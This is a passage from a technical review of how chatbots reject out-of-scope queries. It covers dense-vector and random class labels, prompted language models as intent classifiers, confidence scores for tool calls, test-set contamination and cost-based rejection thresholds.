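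Research on image classifiers gives some support to the idea that labels don't need meaning. In *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained networks to output a spectrogram, a picture of sound, of a voice saying the class name. They then cut the spectrograms into 64 slices and shuffled them, which destroyed the word. For one network classifying pictures into ten classes, accuracy was 92.7% with the spoken names, 92.9% with the shuffled ones and 93.2% with ordinary labels. Both kinds of spectrogram also made the network harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures. Chen and colleagues did not test rejection.

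### Two intents on a plane

Pinhanez and Cavalin give a geometric explanation. Suppose a chatbot has two intents, lost card and transfer, with the one-hot labels (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network turns each message into two numbers between −1 and 1, which define a point in a square. A rejection rule divides this square into an area for each intent and an area where the chatbot rejects the message. They count the ways these areas can border each other.

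| Rule | Arrangements, two intents | Arrangements, $c$ intents |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2 | $c$ |
| Distance to one-hot labels | 2 | $c$ |
| Distance to freely placed vectors | 12 | at least $c(c+1)/2$ |

With softmax, the two probabilities add up to one, so every output lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A threshold above 0.5 creates a rejected stretch in the middle of the line that separates the two intents. At 0.5 or below, the two intents meet. Pinhanez and Cavalin count this as a second arrangement, with a rejected area below the line. But no softmax output falls there, so the chatbot would accept every query.

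When it rejects by distance, the chatbot accepts any output inside a disc around one of the labels. Discs with a radius below 0.71 don't touch, and a single rejected area surrounds them. Between 0.71 and 1, they overlap and cut off the corner near (1, 1), where outputs score high on both intents, from the rest of the rejected area.

Freely placed vectors allow more arrangements. If the two vectors are at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) and each disc has a radius of 0.6, the discs overlap in the middle and reach the top and bottom edges of the square, which splits the rejected area into left and right pieces. Other placements split it into three or four pieces, some of which border only one intent. The total of twelve counts mirror images separately.

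Much of this depends on the edges of the square. If outputs could fall anywhere on the plane, the area outside two equal discs would always be a single piece, and only two arrangements would remain, with the discs either touching or apart. The edges matter less when there are more intents than dimensions. For example, three discs on a plane can enclose a gap, and the chatbot would reject any query whose output falls in the gap.

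For larger numbers of intents, Pinhanez and Cavalin add one intent at a time and show that the $(c+1)$th adds at least $c+1$ new arrangements. They write that the total exceeds $c^2$, but the sum is about half that. For 150 intents, the proof guarantees 11,325 arrangements, not 22,500. The true number may well be higher, and either figure is far above the 150 that one-hot labels allow.

### From possible shapes to accuracy

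The count describes what shapes the rejected area could take, but for two reasons it doesn't show that any of them would catch more out-of-scope queries.

The areas lie in the network's output, and the network can greatly rearrange messages before they get there. It can send questions about mortgages and questions about football to the same spot between two labels, even if they have nothing in common. One rejected area may therefore be enough.

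Training also does not reward the network for using the extra shapes. The network is trained only on supported messages and learns to place them near their class vectors, so whether an unfamiliar message falls into a gap is largely chance.

Pinhanez and Cavalin did not measure which arrangement any of their classifiers had, so their experiment can't link a richer arrangement to better rejection. One of their comparisons counts against the theory, because softmax and distance to one-hot labels allow equally many arrangements, yet distance was much better at rejecting out-of-scope queries.

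### The best of thousands

Pinhanez and Cavalin tested the random vectors alongside the word graph in the 2022 experiment from the previous section, with the same four datasets and fixed sentence encoder. For each vector length, they generated 500 random sets of class vectors and trained a classifier on each. They tried ten lengths on each HINT3 dataset, or 5,000 classifiers per dataset. They did one training run each for softmax, distance to one-hot labels and the word graph.

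The table shows the vector length with the lowest reported false acceptance rate (FAR) for each dataset. Each cell gives the FAR, then the in-scope error rate (ISER), in percent.

| Dataset | Vector length | Softmax | Reported best | Average of 500 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 30 | 27.8 / 19.8 | 21.5 / 24.5 | 28.4 / 23.1 |
| Curekart | 10 | 52.2 / 13.5 | 35.6 / 17.0 | 49.9 / 15.8 |
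| Powerplay11 | 10 | 39.9 / 33.7 | 29.5 / 42.1 | 34.8 / 42.8 |
| CLINC150 | 30 | 16.5 / 5.1 | 9.5 / 5.8 | 10.2 / 5.5 |

The reported best FAR is 6 to 17 points below softmax's. The ISER is higher in every row, by 8.4 points on Powerplay11 and 0.7 on CLINC150.

Pinhanez and Cavalin label all the figures in the "reported best" column as minimums over the 500 sets, but many are higher than the averages, which is impossible for a minimum. On SOFMattress with vectors of 25 numbers, the "minimum" ISER is 28.5% and the average is 23.4%. The most likely explanation is that they picked the set with the lowest equal error rate (EER) and reported its FAR and ISER. Each cell would then describe one real classifier, whereas true minimums could come from two different ones. This still doesn't explain the "minimum" FAR on CLINC150 with vectors of 10 numbers, which is 19.1%, more than twice the average of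 8.5%, although the standard deviation is only 0.8 points.

If the pairs belong together, better rejection doesn't always lower accuracy. On Powerplay11 with vectors of 25 numbers, the reported pair is 29.7% and 33.3%, both better than softmax's results.

The researchers chose these sets by their results on the test data, and the best of 500 tries will look good even if the typical try does not. When 500 values follow a bell curve, the lowest is usually about three standard deviations below the average. On SOFMattress with vectors of 100 numbers, the EER averaged 25.0% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the lowest was 20.2%, or 2.8 standard deviations below the average. Some of the variation between sets may be real, but the rest comes from how well a set happens to suit the 397 test messages, and a chatbot with new customers would lose that part of the improvement.

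### What a typical set achieves

A developer who generates one random set should expect the average result. On SOFMattress, the average set in the table was slightly worse than softmax on both measures. On Curekart, its FAR was 2.3 points lower than softmax's and its ISER 2.3 points higher. On Powerplay11, its FAR was 5.1 points lower, but its ISER was 9.1 points higher.

Random class vectors clearly succeeded only on CLINC150. Their average FAR there was 6.3 points lower than softmax's, and their higher ISER amounts to about 18 more misclassified queries out of 4,500. If each classifier rejects in-scope queries at its EER, the earlier limits imply an in-scope accuracy with rejection of 84.1% to 89.2% for softmax and 86.1% to 91.6% for the average random set. The ranges overlap, but the random set probably handles more supported queries correctly.

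The EER is more reliable than the FAR here because the reported FARs seem to come from thresholds that differ in strictness. On CLINC150, vectors of 10 numbers and vectors of 300 had almost the same average EER, 10.1% and 10.0%, but their average FARs were 8.5% and 17.7%. The next table compares EERs, in percent. It uses the best-performing length for the random vectors, which favours them.

| Dataset | Softmax | One-hot labels with distance | Word graph | Random, average | Random, lowest |
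|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 25.9 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
| Curekart | 47.4 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 34.4 |
| Powerplay11 | 38.1 | 33.1 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| CLINC150 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |

On all four datasets, the average random set beats softmax, and one-hot labels with distance narrowly beat the average random set. They keep the ISER slightly below softmax's on CLINC150 (5.0%) and Curekart (13.3%), but raise it by about two points on Powerplay11 and about five on SOFMattress.

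Pinhanez and Cavalin are probably right that knowledge about the intents explains little of the word graph's advantage over softmax. The word graph's EER was within 1.5 points of that of one-hot labels with distance on every dataset, higher on some and lower on others. But this comparison weakens their own explanation, because one-hot labels with distance achieved most of the improvement without dense vectors.

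The words may still help a little compared with random placement. On CLINC150, the word graph's vectors of 200 numbers had an average EER of 8.0%, while the random vectors closest to that length, with 150 and 300 numbers, averaged 9.7% and 10.0%. A direct test would keep the word graph's vectors but assign them to the intents at random. Any loss in performance would measure what the words contribute.

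### Equal spacing as a suspect

Pinhanez and Cavalin blame the equal distances between one-hot labels. Random vectors can test this, because the distances between them become more nearly equal as the vectors get longer. If every number is random between −1 and 1, two vectors of 10 numbers are about 2.5 apart, give or take 0.5. Two vectors of 150 numbers are about 10 apart, also give or take 0.5, so the distances vary by only about 5%.

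The evidence that equal spacing hurts is mixed. On CLINC150, the average EER was about 8.4% for vectors of 20 to 50 numbers and rose to between 9.7% and 10.0% for 100 or more, which fits the idea. But one-hot labels, which are exactly equally spaced, did better than any of these vectors when used with distance, and on SOFMattress the longer vectors had slightly lower average EERs than the shorter ones. With 150 intents and only 10 numbers per vector, some vectors end up close together by chance, and the average ISER on CLINC150 was 9.6%, compared with 5.5% for vectors of 30 numbers.

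Results from image classification also make equal spacing an unlikely culprit. Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix*, fixed the class vectors at equal angles, as far apart as possible. For $c$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is

$$-\frac{1}{c-1}$$

With 150 classes, the angle between class vectors is 90.4°, barely more than the 90° between one-hot labels. Accuracy on a set of 100 image classes rose from 75.8% to 76.5%. In one rejection test, which used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, AUROC rose from 73.9% to 85.4%. With photographs of places, AUROC rose by at most 1.5 points, and the false positive rate at 95% true positives rose slightly. Letting the network adjust the vectors during training lowered accuracy.

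If neither the meaning of the class vectors nor their uneven spacing explains the gains, the switch from softmax to distance might. That switch changed both the training loss and the rule for rejecting queries. The softmax network was trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, while the others minimised the squared distance to the correct class vector.

The loss alone probably doesn't explain the gains in general. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that classifiers trained with cross-entropy detected unfamiliar images better than those trained with squared error. The rejection rule is a more likely explanation. Shen and colleagues, for instance, more than halved the FAR of an ordinary BERT classifier by using Mahalanobis scores, without retraining it. However, neither result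 comes from the IBM team's classifiers, so the cause of their gains remains uncertain.

### Searching for better vectors

Random trial and error is inefficient, as Pinhanez and Cavalin acknowledge, so they proposed an algorithm to improve a random set step by step:

1. Train a network to map the training messages to the current class vectors.
2. Compute the network's average output for each intent.
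3. Move every class vector a small step away from these averages, to spread the intents out.
4. Repeat, either with a new network or by continuing to train the old one.

The printed update formula has the wrong sign and would pull the vectors towards the averages, but the text makes clear that the intention is to push them away. This aim is a little odd given their theory, because spreading the vectors as far apart as possible leads back towards equal spacing, and the formula that Kasarla and colleagues use gives the most widely separated directions without any search.

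Pinhanez and Cavalin ran the algorithm for 1,000 rounds on SOFMattress, with a new network each time. The lowest FAR was 19.4%, in round 619, compared with 21.5% for the best random set, a difference of three or four out-of-scope messages. The lowest ISER was 19.8%, the same as softmax's, but it came from a different classifier, in round 394. They saw no sign of the FAR settling at a low value. Without that, picking the best of 1,000 rounds on the test data has the same weakness as picking the best of 500 random sets, and the small gain may come from having more tries.

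### The 2024 version

Two years later the same researchers published a revised paper, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2024), *Theoretical and Empirical Advantages of Dense-Vector to One-Hot Encoding of Intent Classes*. It keeps the geometric argument, including the mistaken $c^2$, and reports the same best results. It leaves out the search algorithm, and the researchers write that a method for finding good vectors "has eluded our efforts". It also leaves out the table of averages, so someone who reads only this version can't see how an ordinary random set performs.

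Its introduction gives a more modest improvement in EER, 8% to 21%, while the results sections of both papers report 23% to 35% relative to softmax. The lower figures match a comparison with the best non-random method on each dataset. This is a fairer test, but it still uses the best of 500 sets. Cavalin and Pinhanez also concede that random vectors lower in-scope accuracy somewhat, and that they did not test stronger methods such as Mahalanobis distance.

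They still write that random sampling seems better than one-hot encodings when a developer has no knowledge about the intents. The 2022 averages support this only in the comparison with softmax, and only for rejection. A developer could generate many sets of random vectors and keep the best, but choosing between them requires out-of-scope examples that are separate from the test data. One-hot labels with distance need such examples only to set the threshold, and they take one training run instead of 500.

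## Large language models as intent classifiers

A large language model can sort queries into intents without training on the chatbot's own examples. Developers list the supported intents in a prompt, with an option for queries that fit none of them, and ask the model to choose one. Claude Haiku caught more out-of-scope queries this way than a trained RoBERTa classifier did, but classified fewer supported queries correctly.

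### The prompt

In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) told the model to act as an out-of-domain intent detector, listed the supported intents, and asked for either the matching label or the word "unknown". The user's message came at the end of the prompt. A second version added a few example messages after each intent.

Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, used a more elaborate prompt. For each query, it included the most similar training messages from every intent, along with a description of each intent that a language model had written in advance. They also replaced the intents' names with random codes so that the model had to rely on the descriptions and examples.

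Adding an intent to a large language model classifier requires editing the prompt but no retraining. In Rodrigues and Vas' test with two apps, RoBERTa could not recognise any of the second app's intents, while Claude Haiku scored 93.9% on them once it was given the list.

A language model can also answer with a label that isn't on the list. With 150 intents in the prompt, ChatGPT did this for about 8.5% of Wang and colleagues' test messages. When asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100, it returned "math", which was not a supported intent. Wang and colleagues count such answers as failures, but a chatbot could treat any unlisted label as a rejection. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which tests prompted models on scanned documents, counts unlisted labels as rejections.

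### Wording and list length instead of a threshold

The basic prompt has no threshold to adjust, but its wording affects how readily the model rejects queries. Wang and colleagues tried several wordings with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023.

| Prompt | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% | 49.5% |
| Name the new intent instead of answering "unknown" | 63.3% | 28.4% |
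| Give a reason before the answer | 55.5% | 42.0% |
| Parts in a different order | 51.8% | 33.4% |

Asking the model to name new intents made it accept more in-scope and out-of-scope queries, as lowering a threshold would. The last two prompts made the model worse on both measures, which moving a threshold cannot do.

Prompt wording still affects how often newer models reject out-of-scope inputs. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* tested four models on documents that belonged to none of sixteen categories. Depending on the prompt, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37.2% and 64.2% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3.1% and 20.1%. The study did not measure how often the models wrongly rejected documents that did belong to a category, so it can't show whether a prompt that caught more out-of-scope documents helped the model recognise them or only made it reject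 more documents of every kind.

The number of intents and examples in the prompt matters too. Wang and colleagues varied both numbers in ChatGPT's prompts and compared it with UniNL, a trained classifier that rejects queries based on their distance from training messages. Each cell gives in-scope accuracy, then out-of-scope recall.

| Intents listed | No examples | One per intent | Five per intent | UniNL |
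|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.4% / 72.6% | 90.0% / 88.5% | 90.0% / 88.9% | 78.4% / 90.9% |
| 20 | 74.8% / 48.5% | 79.3% / 62.4% | 88.3% / 65.8% | 73.2% / 87.9% |
| 40 | 67.3% / 31.9% | 76.5% / 45.6% | 86.8% / 32.8% | 86.9% / 77.3% |

With 20 intents, the examples improved both ChatGPT's in-scope accuracy and its out-of-scope recall. With 40, going from one example to five raised in-scope accuracy by about 10 points but lowered out-of-scope recall by about 13, so the extra examples mostly made the model accept more queries. UniNL's recall also fell as the number of intents grew, but much less.

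Broad intents also make unsupported queries harder to detect. When Arora and colleagues combined narrow shopping intents, such as recommending a laptop by price or by delivery date, into wider ones, the language models became much worse at separating supported from unsupported queries, although their in-scope accuracy hardly changed. A developer who merges intents to shorten the prompt may therefore lose some of the benefit.

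The 2024 results were poor when the unsupported queries came from the chatbot's own domain. Given a list of 75% of BANKING77's intents and no examples, ChatGPT rejected only 15.6% of queries from the held-out intents, while UniNL rejected 85.7%. ChatGPT's in-scope accuracy was also 19 points lower than UniNL's. For example, when a customer asked whether a top-up had been cancelled, ChatGPT chose an intent about charges for topping up by bank transfer.

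A stronger model was not necessarily better at rejecting out-of-scope queries. In the test with 20 intents and no examples, GPT-4's in-scope accuracy was 87.5%, almost 13 points higher than ChatGPT's, but its out-of-scope recall was 49.5%, only one point higher.

### Confidence scores and requests that fit no tool

Developers who want an adjustable threshold can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways. They can use the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text as it writes, or the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many possible continuations. They can also run the same prompt several times and measure how often the answers agree, or ask the model to judge its own answer. The last two methods need extra model calls for every query.

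The probability a language model assigns to its output text is a usable measure of its confidence in an intent only if the model usually writes a valid label. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* therefore limits its analysis of confidence to one dataset with short intent names.

*SCOPE* shows that such scores can fail when intents are similar. It used the highest output probability from Llama 2 7B to separate supported from unsupported queries. The AUROC was about 90% when the two groups came from different CLINC150 domains, but 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing, when they came from different BANKING77 intents. A small classifier using the same model's internal state reached 95.8% on BANKING77, but it was trained on out-of-scope examples, so the comparison was unequal.

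The most detailed recent comparison of confidence scores comes from work on assistants that choose between tools instead of intents. Arora and colleagues noted in 2024 that chatbots were starting to use intent detection to pick tools. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats deciding whether an agent should handle a request as the same kind of problem as detecting unfamiliar inputs.

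In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, a user asked for the area of a triangle when the only tool was a body-mass-index calculator. Gemma 3 4B called the calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. Their software holds back a call when a score passes a threshold. They set the threshold on separate data, at a level intended to block 5% of the calls that users needed.

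| Score | Unsuitable calls stopped | Needed calls blocked | Correct calls lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 41.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Share of repeated answers that make no call | 26.5% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Model's judgement of its own call | 39.1% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| T-Lens | 56.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Classifier trained on labelled calls | 61.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% |

T-Lens combines entropy with two signals from the model's internal state, one for uncertainty and one for whether the tool fits. Malagnino and colleagues set every method to block exactly 5% of needed calls. At that setting, T-Lens blocked 52% of unsuitable calls and entropy blocked 35%. Measuring uncertainty alone misses many errors because a model can be confident and still call the wrong tool. On another benchmark, MetaTool, T-Lens blocked only 17% of unsuitable calls.

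The last column counts only calls that would have succeeded. It is lower than the share of needed calls blocked, because many of the blocked calls were wrong anyway. These percentages leave out requests where a model had already declined to use a tool.

In other tests, too, models accept tools that don't fit. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models correctly declined irrelevant tools 80.2% of the time on average, and that error rates in open models reached 37.5%. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) warns that many test questions are too easy because the irrelevant tool doesn't take the right kind of input. A harder case is a tool for looking up Nintendo Switch games when the user asks about PlayStation games. Near out-of-scope queries are difficult for an intent classifier in the same way.

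Telling a model to be careful can make it too cautious. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), models failed to answer some ordinary questions when an unnecessary tool was available, even when they didn't use it. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers, but the models then used the tool somewhat less when they needed it. A test that checks only whether a model avoids using an irrelevant tool would miss both problems.

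### A 2026 comparison on CLINC150

The calculation used earlier to estimate RoBERTa's false rejections from Rodrigues and Vas' figures also works for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no training examples.

| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope, right intent | 4,320 | 4,014 |
| In-scope, wrong intent | about 169 | about 328 |
| In-scope, rejected | about 11 | about 158 |
| Out-of-scope, rejected | 581 | 856 |
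| Out-of-scope, accepted | 419 | 144 |

Haiku handled 306 fewer supported queries correctly than RoBERTa did. About half of that difference came from extra false rejections and half from choosing the wrong intent. Haiku wrongly rejected about 3.5% of supported queries, compared with 0.2% for RoBERTa, so the two systems were not equally strict.

The paper calls the in-scope accuracy of RoBERTa and Haiku comparable, although RoBERTa's is 6.8 points higher. Over all 5,500 test queries, RoBERTa gets 89.1% right and Haiku 88.5%, but this near tie depends on 18% of the queries being out-of-scope. With the same in-scope and out-of-scope accuracies, Haiku would get more queries right overall only if at least about 20% were out-of-scope.

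With a stricter setting, a trained RoBERTa classifier can do better than Haiku on both supported and out-of-scope queries, even without learning from out-of-scope examples. When Shen and colleagues' regularised RoBERTa, described earlier, rejected 5% of CLINC150's supported queries, it accepted 11.8% of the out-of-scope ones, compared with 14.4% for Haiku. By the limits derived earlier, it handled at least 92.1% of supported queries correctly, compared with 89.2% for Haiku.

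On this test set, most of the language model's apparent advantage in rejection comes from comparing it with a very lenient classifier. Haiku's performance is still impressive for a model given no examples of any intent, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that examples would improve its in-scope accuracy. Larger models may also do better than Haiku, which is small. The comparison provides little evidence about near queries in a single domain, where the 2024 models did worst.

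Smaller open models are not an easy substitute. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tested 41 models with at most 9 billion parameters, without training them on the intents. They averaged 46.8% accuracy on CLINC150, and none reached 80% on BANKING77. On HINT3's gaming dataset, the best model scored 53.7%. These scores measure how often the models chose the right intent and don't cover rejection of out-of-scope queries.

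Haiku took a median of 981 milliseconds per query, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and cost $0.25 per 1,000 queries. At that price, classifying a chatbot's 800,000 typed questions a day would cost about $200, so the delay may matter more than the cost for many companies.

### Sending only uncertain queries to the language model

A chatbot can avoid most of the delay by letting a small classifier classify the easy queries. Arora and colleagues ran theirs up to 20 times per query, switching off a random part of the network each time. They treated disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty and sent the uncertain queries to a language model.

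With Claude 3 Haiku and 20 runs, this hybrid took 55% as long as sending every query to the language model. Its F1 averaged 69.7% over six datasets, compared with 73.6% for the language model alone and 65.8% for the small classifier. The hybrid comes within two points of the language model, as the paper claims, only if the dataset whose queries differed most from the training data is excluded.

Arora and colleagues also tried to improve rejection by splitting the task in two. Mistral 7B first chooses a supported intent, with no option to reject. The software then compares the model's internal representation of the query with those of that intent's training messages, and rejects the query if its representation is too different from theirs.

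*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* uses a different hybrid, called UDRIL. A small encoder, DistilBERT, picks an intent, and UDRIL checks how well the query's embedding can be rebuilt from patterns in the training messages. If it can't be rebuilt well, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B chooses among DistilBERT's top three intents and "out of scope".

Fine-tuning Llama required no out-of-scope messages. To teach it to reject queries, the researchers took supported messages and listed three wrong intents with each, so that "out of scope" became the right answer. As a result, Llama also learned to reject supported queries when the correct intent is missing from DistilBERT's top three.

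The table compares these methods on HINT3's real customer messages. Each cell gives in-scope accuracy, then out-of-scope recall.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B, prompt only | Mistral 7B, two steps | UDRIL, most queries routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 84.2% / 46.5% | 76.7% / 71.5% | 75.9% / 84.0% |
| Curekart | 86.3% / 37.6% | 73.6% / 78.2% | 83.0% / 74.4% |
| Powerplay11 | 68.9% / 20.5% | 41.1% / 95.0% | 55.7% / 74.8% |

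Both methods caught many more out-of-scope messages than the prompt alone but classified fewer in-scope ones correctly. The two-step method reduced in-scope accuracy on Powerplay11 by almost 28 points. Overall accuracy still rose from 35.7% to 78.0%, because about 68% of the test messages were out-of-scope. With the same error rates, the method would have lowered overall accuracy for any chatbot where fewer than about 27% of messages were out-of-scope.

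On data from the researchers' own deployed system, UDRIL did better on both measures. When every query went to Llama, fine-tuning it raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and in-scope accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6%. On HINT3, fine-tuning lowered in-scope accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.2 to 6.3 points. The researchers suggest this happens when the first classifier is weak.

Routing also limits how many out-of-scope queries the system can catch. DistilBERT can't reject queries, so the chatbot accepts every out-of-scope query that doesn't reach Llama. On Curekart, between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope queries reached Llama, depending on the routing threshold. At the threshold that sent the fewest to Llama, even a perfect language model could have caught only 70% of them.

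### A hybrid that mostly accepts more

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* tests routing on conversations between several people. In one of its two collections, visitors talk to a receptionist robot in a hospital. The researchers trained BERT five times on ten examples per intent and sent queries to a language model when the five versions disagreed. They also shortened the list of intents in the prompt, adding intents from the most probable down until their probabilities totaled at least 85%.

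The published percentages are consistent with a hospital test set of 133 in-scope and 27 out-of-scope messages, so the counts can be calculated. The language model is a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| System | In-scope, right intent | In-scope, rejected | Out-of-scope, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 67 | 63 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 119 | 5 | 7 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 with all intents | 121 | 3 | 6 |
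| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 with the shorter list | 122 | 4 | 9 |

The paper reports that the last system, a hybrid, had an out-of-scope F1 of 45.0%, up from 40.7% for BERT. But the hybrid caught only 9 of the 27 unsupported messages, while BERT caught 23. The hybrid's F1 was higher because BERT also rejected 63 supported messages. For most chatbots the hybrid would be far more useful, since it handled 55 more supported messages correctly. The shorter list improved rejection by only three messages.

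In the other collection, television dialogue labeled with 30 intents, the same hybrid raised in-scope accuracy from 10.5% to 41.7% and lowered out-of-scope F1 from 49.4% to 29.5%. People who had seen ten examples per intent reached 64.3% in-scope accuracy and 62.8% out-of-scope F1, so the labels are hard to apply.

On the hospital conversations, routing with the shorter list cut the average response time from 4.0 to 2.2 seconds for Llama 3 70B and from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds for Mixtral. BERT's five runs took 0.065 seconds in total. Llama 3 was the model least likely to reject a message. With routing and the full list, it rejected none of the 27 unsupported messages.

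### Test queries the model may have seen

CLINC150 has been public since 2019, and its test queries, including the 1,000 out-of-scope ones, can be downloaded with their labels, as Löwe and Silcock describe. A language model may have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination, and its results could then overstate how well it would handle new messages.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes training text that contains only the test questions from text that also contains the answers. If the answers are there, the test set is no longer suitable for measuring performance. The questions alone can still distort tests that give a model few or no examples, such as Haiku's. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) argues that nobody can avoid contamination completely and that researchers should measure it for each benchmark.

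*IntentGPT* (2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 could recite examples from CLINC150 and BANKING77. The model correctly described the datasets' subject matter, number of examples and splits, but it made up new examples when asked for existing ones. This suggests that GPT-4 could not recite the test sets, though it might still have recognised a test query in a prompt. ChatGPT's poor results on the same datasets show that public test data does not guarantee a high score. Rodrigues and Vas report no memorisation check for Haiku, so its 85.6% recall may be somewhat too high.

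Holding out intents does not remove the problem. A model that has memorized a message's original label can reject the message because that label is missing from the prompt. A new request would not provide this clue. Arora and colleagues replaced the intent names with codes, which makes this harder, but the model could still have memorized the messages.

Testing on private data avoids most of the risk of contamination. Arora and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku caught 96.1%, 59.3% and 3.6% of out-of-scope queries on three private shopping datasets, compared with 56% to 74% on the public HINT3 datasets. The private results vary too much to show whether contamination raised the public ones. A better test would compare a model's scores on CLINC150 with its scores on a new set written after its training cutoff, containing new queries for the same intents and new out-of-scope queries from the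 same kinds of prompts.

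## Choosing a threshold for a working chatbot

A developer can use a labelled test set to estimate how often each threshold would reject supported queries and accept out-of-scope ones. Choosing between thresholds also requires knowing how much each kind of mistake costs the business and what share of incoming queries is out-of-scope.

### Chow's rule

If a classifier's best guess has probability $p$ of being right and a wrong answer costs $c_w$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$. Rejecting costs $c_r$. The chatbot should therefore reject a query when

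$$1-p > \frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold according to how much worse a wrong answer is than a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the rule's cost model to a 1970 paper by Chow. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a rejection, the threshold is 0.75. If the two are equally bad, the chatbot should never reject a supported query, because even a poor guess is no worse on average than a refusal.

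*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, which compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from rejecting. These losses can then differ between intents. A bank might treat a wrongly started transfer as 20 times as bad as a rejection and a wrong answer about opening hours as 1.5 times as bad, which gives thresholds of 0.95 and 0.33.

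Some businesses can't estimate how much a rejected query costs them. They can instead cap the error rate among accepted queries and accept as many as possible, or fix the share of queries to accept and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* covers both options.

The rule needs each estimated probability to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true one. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But if a classifier is right only 70% of the time when its score is 0.80, a developer who wants 75% certainty will accept queries with that score when the chatbot should reject them. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural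 networks. For supported queries, a developer can at least check them by grouping labelled queries by score and counting how many the classifier got right in each group.

### Why unfamiliar queries break the rule

That check doesn't help with out-of-scope queries, because the classifier calculates the probability as if every query belonged to a supported intent. In the earlier banking example, an unsupported mortgage question got the same 84.4% as a top-up question.

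Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that a threshold on the top probability can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions about classes missing from the training data. For example, suppose a chatbot supports two intents, and customers sometimes ask for an unsupported third. One query has a 45% chance of belonging to each supported intent and a 10% chance of belonging to the third. For another query, the chances are 5%, 5% and 90%. A classifier trained only on the two supported intents gives both queries a top probability of 50%, so no threshold can accept the first and reject the second.

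The best possible rule has an extra term. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, give separate costs to accepting an out-of-scope query ($c_a$) and to refusing one correctly ($c_o$). If a share $\pi$ of all queries is out-of-scope, the chatbot should reject query $x$ when

$$(1-p)\,c_w + (c_a - c_o)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > c_r$$

Here $g(x)$ is how many times more common such a query is among out-of-scope queries than among in-scope ones. If there is no out-of-scope traffic, the extra term disappears, leaving Chow's rule.

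Suppose rejecting a supported query costs 1, any wrong answer costs 3, a correct refusal is free, and one query in six is out-of-scope. The first term is 0.156 × 3, or about 0.47, for both the top-up question and the mortgage question. If $g$ is 0.1 for the top-up question, the extra term is 3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the chatbot answers it. If $g$ is 10 for the mortgage question, the extra term is 6, so the chatbot rejects it.

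*Know When to Abstain* (2025) reaches a similar result by dividing queries into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. The best score is the ratio of a query's probability in one group to its probability in the other. Out-of-scope queries have no correct intent, so they always count as errors.

Nobody knows $g$ for a real chatbot, so developers must substitute a measure of unfamiliarity, such as distance from the training messages. Narasimhan and colleagues tested two such measures on images. When they trained on 1,000 classes of photographs, adding one measure to the top probability gave better results than the top probability alone on five of eight sets of unfamiliar images, while adding the other gave worse results on all eight. An extra score helps only if it detects the kind of unfamiliar query that customers actually send.

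### When a stricter threshold pays

In the invented example of 1,000 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope queries, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 turned away another 40 in-scope queries (4 percentage points). It also prevented 10 wrong answers to in-scope queries (1 percentage point) and 12 false acceptances of out-of-scope queries (6 percentage points).

Assume that correct refusals are free and that every wrong answer costs $k$ times as much as a wrong refusal. The stricter threshold then pays when

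$$6k\,\pi > (4-k)(1-\pi)$$

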